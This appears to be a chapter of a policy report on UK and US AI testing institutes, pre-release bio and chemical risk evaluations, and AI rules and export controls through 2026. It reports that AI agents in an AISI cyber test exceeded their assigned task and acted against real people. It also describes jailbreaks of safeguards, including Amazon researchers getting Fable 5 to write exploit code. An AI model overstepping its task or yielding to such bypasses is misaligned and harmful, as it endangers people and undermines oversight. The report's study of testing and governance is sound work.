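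Britain turned a government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one during the summit. The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies.

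In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would no longer work on bias or free speech and would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime.

The American institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FedScoop judged that its main role would stay largely the same. The US Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, and CAISI became CAISSI. Its list of duties still has the same wording on biosecurity and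 chemical weapons.

The agency's duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which makes it an unlikely starting point for an international inspectorate.

The British institute has a much larger budget than the American one. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which would be roughly $80 million. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Either figure is a small fraction of the more than $100 million that OpenAI spent training GPT-4. AISI reports more than 30 technical staff on an undated recruitment page, and the number has probably grown since.

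The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that would cost at least $155 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026, a House committee advanced his bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the institute harder to rename or redirect at short notice.

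The institute has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been its acting director.

### A test before release, step by step

Government institutes test AI models under agreements with the developers. The US institute signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and then tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. All these agreements are voluntary and cover evaluation before release and some joint research. In Britain, AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which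 the two have since expanded.

The company then provides the model, usually in several versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest dated account, though SecureBio is a private tester. OpenAI gave it access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. The testers worked with one version with the biological classifiers switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full protection that customers would get. Testing the protected versions shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model.

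The testers next run their tasks. AISI uses several kinds:

- questions that software can mark
- long written assignments, such as instructions for a laboratory procedure
- tasks in which the model works as an agent with software tools
- attempts by specialists to get past the safeguards
- uplift studies

Product schedules limit which of these methods can affect a release. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days and its final report after 18. The laboratory trial of 153 novices took about three months, and a company is unlikely to hold back a product that long for one study. Pre-release tests therefore probably depend mostly on the quicker methods, which provide the least evidence of what a beginner could do by hand.

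The testers then report to the company, which can respond. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off rarely refused one group of dangerous requests, although earlier models had refused them under the same conditions. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the testers had found a weakness in the model's own refusals that the classifiers made up for. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A government institute reports to more people than the developer. AISI sends its findings on chemical and biological risk to leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, according to its paper *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

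The company normally decides whether to release the model. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI played little part. The institute seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

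### What the British tests have found

AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025. That month it published its first broad account of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025 and compares them with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience.

On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, the experts averaged 38 per cent. Models first did better in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60 per cent higher than the experts, equivalent to a mark of about 61 per cent. On a similar chemistry test, the experts averaged 48 per cent, and models were also improving rapidly.

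The gap was larger for troubleshooting, where the question describes an experiment that has gone wrong. In biology, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models a little over 80 per cent. Every leading model AISI tested could beat the experts. Models took longer to overtake experts at interpreting photographs of laboratory work, but did so in mid-2025. This matters for tacit knowledge, because a beginner who can't describe a problem may still be able to photograph it.

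AISI also tested whether models could write instructions for an experiment. Graders scored the instructions out of ten, and a score below five meant that something essential was missing. Models began to produce workable instructions in late 2024, and AISI had some of these tried in a laboratory to check the scoring. In a separate study, non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. The increase in the probability of success is smaller than the increase in the odds. If, for example, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 per cent of the model group did.

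These results are still on paper, but AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more did better. This sounds more alarming than the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models made little measurable difference. But the people who used the model most may also have been the most determined, and AISI published few details of these studies. AISI also found that models could identify the right genetic sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but still struggled to put a whole design together in the correct order.

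In its tests of safeguards, AISI has found weaknesses in every system, although the best-defended ones have become much harder to get past.

Some developers of biological design tools publish a paper about the tool but keep the program private, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's newest biological study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), conducted jointly with SecureBio, tested whether an AI agent could rebuild such a program. Four agents each had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. They received the original training data and either the full paper or only its abstract.

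All four agents matched a private molecular design tool almost exactly on the chosen measure, for about $13 an attempt. On ProteinMPNN, a tool that designs proteins to fit a given shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent of the original's score when given the paper and 101 per cent when given only the abstract. Attempts on that tool cost about $19 each. Two of the four agents ran on downloadable Chinese models, so no American company could have prevented their use.

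No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly by looking up known protein structures instead of training a model to create new ones. The scores on the other tools also warrant caution, because the agents aimed at a single measure that the original developers had less reason to maximise. Two of the three tools were public, and the agents may have remembered parts of them.

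Even so, hiding the program and most of the paper made little difference for the simpler tools once an agent had the data. Developers who want to restrict a dangerous tool might do better to protect the data, though the study did not test what agents could do without it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the work, so a company's safeguards limited what a government institute could measure.

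### Testers and inspectors compared

The OPCW's inspectors are the best comparison, because the BWC has none.

| | UK AISI | US institute | OPCW inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access | By agreement with the company | By agreement with the company | Treaty right to inspect declared sites, or any site after a challenge |
| Independence | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department, with growing White House control | International civil servants |
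| Power to stop a release or close a plant | None | None of its own | None; member states decide what to do |
| Publication | Selected results, mostly combined | Reportedly halted in 2026 | Routine inspection reports are confidential |
| Reach | Cooperating companies and any downloadable model | Cooperating companies and any downloadable model | 193 member states, including China and Russia |

The biggest difference between chemical weapons inspections and AISI's testing is legal access. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that refuses a routine inspection breaks a treaty, whereas a company that refuses to give AISI access to a model has at most broken a promise. Inspectors who find an undeclared chemical also have evidence that a state has failed in its duties, while testers who find that a model gives dangerous advice can point only to the company's own thresholds, which the company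 can rewrite.

Inspectorates have less of an advantage on the other points. An OPCW inspector can't shut a factory, and member states have protected their commercial secrets from publication. The institutes can also test some models without the developer's cooperation. CAISI didn't need help from the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 to assess it, because anyone could download the model. But such tests come after release, when nobody can withdraw the model, and they give no warning of what a Chinese company is still developing.

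### Company goodwill and public silence

Critics object that the institutes need a company's permission to test its models, which gives them a reason not to upset it. They could lose early access to the next model if they published a harsh verdict. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, but so little is published that outsiders would struggle to detect it.

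AISI acknowledged in December 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its public account, published two years after AISI was founded, mostly combines results instead of ranking developers. It shows that some companies protect their models much better than others, but not which ones. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

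The American institute, CAISI, now publishes even less. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on leading models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that publishing them helped America compete. In November the Associated Press was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing them.

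By then the White House was also taking closer control of the institute's staff. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not make the results more independent.

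A detailed test question can teach an attacker something, and naming the model with the weakest safeguards would tell attackers which one to use. These risks justify testers in keeping their questions permanently secret and in waiting to publish a fault while the company repairs it. They are a weaker reason to withhold the name of every model. SecureBio named GPT-6.2 Astra and described the fault it had found two weeks after the release, without explaining how anyone could exploit it.

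The main argument for voluntary testing is that cooperation gives institutes earlier and fuller access. AISI advertises "priority access to top models". OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of its model that it would never sell, and time to report faults before customers could encounter them. An inspector who could demand only the finished product would have seen it refuse every request and missed the underlying weakness. A reluctant company could also respond slowly to a legal demand and keep its engineers from helping.

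This is a strong argument for keeping voluntary cooperation, but a weaker one against adding legal duties. A law could guarantee some access to every developer's strongest models and leave willing companies free to offer more. It could also prevent a company from shutting out a tester for publishing an unwelcome result.

Government testers need oversight too. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI reported this failure, which embarrassed no company, more fully than it reports most of its findings about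 companies' failures.

### Cuts to America's biosecurity staff

A warning from a test institute is of little use unless somebody in government understands it and can act on it. By the end of President Biden's term, a White House team of about 30 people coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials. The Trump administration cut that team in 2025, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

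The administration also closed the White House pandemic office and a health security unit in the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and of the intelligence director's office that handled biological threats. CAISI is supposed to develop its tests with Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, so these cuts probably left it with fewer partners and fewer officials to read its findings. The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had just given it more testing to do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes the plan's instruction to build national security tests with those agencies and keep the tests up to date.

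The cuts also slowed work on screening DNA orders. President Trump had called for a revised screening policy by August 2025, but it had still not appeared a year later.

Some rebuilding began in 2026. The White House reopened its pandemic office that spring because of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, not because of AI. In August it was preparing a biosecurity initiative that involved its cyber office and a senior health official. The administration says it has worked on AI and biological safety for more than a year, and that Biden's policies were too limited. Outside experts consider the rebuilding inadequate. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged the president to restore White House capacity.

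Britain launched an AI Biosecurity Lab in October with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will use AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats, which is different from testing models.

The US government has got some of the expertise it lacked from the industry. OpenAI has held several briefings on biological risks for the White House and half a dozen agencies, and has worked with the administration on a version of its model for biodefence. Officials have therefore been learning about these risks partly from a company whose claims about its own models they need to judge.

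## From promises to law and release controls

Governments depend on AI companies for expertise but have still made rules for them. Since 2023, the US federal government, two American states and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary system into legal duties, and in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. All these measures apply to developers or their customers, not to other countries.

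| Measure | Who is bound | Duty on biological and chemical risk | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers of very large models | Report results of biological weapons tests | $10,000 fine or a year in prison | Ended January 2025 |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | No AI developer | Screening of DNA orders by federally funded laboratories | Left to later rules | Policy |
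| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, mainly the richest | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million | Due in force January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Assess the risk and reduce it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
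| UK legislation | Nobody | None | None | Promised in 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Nobody | None | None | In force |
| US export control letter (2026) | Anthropic | None | Civil and criminal penalties | Lifted after 18 days |

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, dual-use foundation models (Covington, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. A company that wilfully refused risked a fine too small to matter to a firm that spends $100 million on a model, but the possible prison term might have worried its executives more.

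Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the general threshold and less than three hours to reach the biological one.

Computing power is a convenient trigger for a legal duty because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but it is a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the model behind much of the alarm in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule did not cover it. Developers also learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so each year more capable models fall below a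 fixed threshold.

Companies above the threshold had to describe their training plans and their protection against theft, and hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The testing clause did not mention chemical weapons or require companies to run such tests, and a bad result would not have stopped a release. The government did gain a right to this information, which the July 2023 pledges had not given it.

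In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office and rescinded the order within hours. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that he had called the duty to share test results one of his predecessor's most "radical practices". His argument was about innovation and China's progress. Nobody in the new administration argued publicly that the biological danger had passed. Companies kept testing for it but no longer had to tell the government what they found.

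The AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July, acknowledged that AI could create new ways for people to make harmful pathogens, and proposed to address this risk mainly through DNA screening. Like President Biden's order, the plan would have required institutions that receive federal research money to buy DNA from suppliers that screen, but it called for enforcement instead of voluntary assurances. The rules needed to impose this requirement were still missing a year later. The plan also called for more government testing of AI models, but it put no duty on developers and encouraged them to release open-weight models.

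### California, New York and Brussels

California filled part of the gap on 29 September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state's emergency office assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents. The law uses the same threshold as the Biden order, 10²⁶ training operations, but most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

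Weapons are central to the law's definition of catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do so is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes information already available in much the same form without a model, so its definition includes something like a test for uplift.

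Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for not requiring developers to reduce a catastrophic risk they find. This is nearly right, but a large developer must describe how it will reduce catastrophic risks, and California can fine it for breaking its own framework. A developer's duty to reduce risk therefore depends on what it promises, and it can change a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but it could not have ignored the promise while leaving it on its website.

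New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The remaining differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new state office to receive the reports.

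Both state laws are vulnerable to federal action. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage state AI rules and seek a federal law that would override them, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The order can't repeal state laws, and the Justice Department's one known intervention was against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress could override state AI laws, and a bipartisan draft bill that Pillsbury (2026) describes would have temporarily suspended some of them.

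The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and requires the provider to assess and reduce such risks. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, describes chemical and biological risks in terms of lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition or use. That wording comes almost unchanged from a voluntary pledge to look for such risks, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, and it became part of European law within a year.

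A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists CBRN weapons as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, and signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act some other way. As in California, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but in the EU the European Commission can disagree. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines.

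None of these laws replaced the Biden order's lower threshold for biology. SB 53 and the European rules apply to general-purpose models, so specialised biological design tools fall outside both, however powerful they are.

Britain, which had organised the first summit and the Seoul commitments, has no equivalent law. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, said ministers would seek to legislate, but they had published no bill by the end of 2025. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, published in June 2026, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still described AISI's testing as voluntary, though they thought the testing gave government a more institutional role than the American arrangements did.

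### The order of June 2026

President Trump's order on frontier models responded to fears of hacking, particularly the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump then postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. He signed the order on 2 June. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive change from the May draft: the government would get a model up to 30 days early, instead of 90.

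*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and may help officials choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

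Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would have blocked compulsory review because the order cites no statute that would support it. The article also points out, as most press coverage did not, that the 30 days run until trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no deadline for public release. In principle, a company and the government could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

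The criteria are mostly secret. The cyber threshold is classified, and the NSA both sets and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends fixing this by bringing in federally funded research centres as outside assessors. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, which do not exist. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and gave it only to participating companies. The framework is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that, for such documents, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

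### How two models went off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, but gave only a small group of cyber defenders access to Mythos 5. On 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He said it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. News Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

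Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The company later worked out the reason. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has a product to defend, but the government has published no evidence of its own to compare with the company's account.

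Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement covering every foreigner. The department had also told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was pending in Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

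Members of Congress also wanted to know the criteria. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The members asked whether other models had the same ability, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

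On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company had also made voluntary commitments after the government took its best products off the market. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

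OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials in the month before its 26 June launch and, at their request, limited the launch to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

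### Licensing or cooperation

Critics on the left and right reached the same conclusion about these events. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the president now decides, without authority from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, called the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The critics are partly worried about favouritism, because if outsiders cannot see the rules, they cannot tell whether officials have applied them equally. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its dealings with the Defense Department.

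On the other reading, officials used an emergency power once, clumsily, and then went back to asking for voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409 imposes no penalties. Levi and colleagues called the American approach comparatively light-touch, but warned that companies that stay out might lose government contracts or early access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The controls applied only to Anthropic and lasted less than three weeks, and the government removed them once the company had dealt with the complaint.

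The Center for American Progress calls the June letter a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer. Legally it probably isn't one, since the disclaimer says only that a section of the order does not authorise licensing, and the letter relied on export law. That distinction is of little practical help to developers. The action against Anthropic was closer to a recall than to licensing, because the company had released Fable 5 without needing permission. The GPT-5.6 case looks more like licensing, although no rule required OpenAI to wait. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what the government could do to a competitor. Whether this amounted to licensing depends on whether OpenAI would have received a similar letter if it had refused, and no company is known to have refused such a request.

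The Center accepts that a president may need the power to stop a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide for it with disclosure and court review. Anthropic takes nearly the same position. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the night it lost its models, the company said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The European Commission already has roughly the same power to block unsafe releases.

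### Where biological and chemical weapons come in

Very little of the American activity in 2026 concerned biological or chemical weapons. Executive Order 14409 mentions neither. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, however much it might help someone make a weapon. The complaint about Fable 5 involved software flaws. OpenAI mentioned classifiers for biological misuse when it previewed GPT-5.6, but it linked the limited launch to the cyber order.

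The legal ground Lutnick chose supports the same conclusion. Letters like his, which tell a company privately that it needs a licence, are an established tool against weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department may send one when an activity might contribute to such weapons, and has regularly done so over chip exports to China. Lutnick could in principle have used that ground, but he relied on emerging technology and military intelligence instead.

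US federal officials used legal compulsion to address hacking, but they still depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements for biology and chemistry. The only federal duty that directly addressed biological weapons ended in January 2025. The remaining legal duties come from California and the European Union, where legislators included weapons in a longer list of catastrophic or systemic risks.

A plausible explanation is that the cyber danger had become visible. Mythos found real flaws in software that banks and hospitals use, and officials could watch it happen. Nobody can demonstrate biological uplift as quickly or safely, and in Anthropic's experience, no government acted on ambiguous biological results. If this explanation is right, a frightening enough biological result might produce the same reaction, and the June letter would be a precedent.

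Export controls would be an odd tool for this purpose, however, because they restrict foreigners. They might hinder a state-linked laboratory abroad if the developer could detect a false identity, but they would not stop an American attacker working at home, a threat that officials have also feared since 2023. To keep dangerous help from such a person, the government would still need the developer's filters or a law setting a standard for them.
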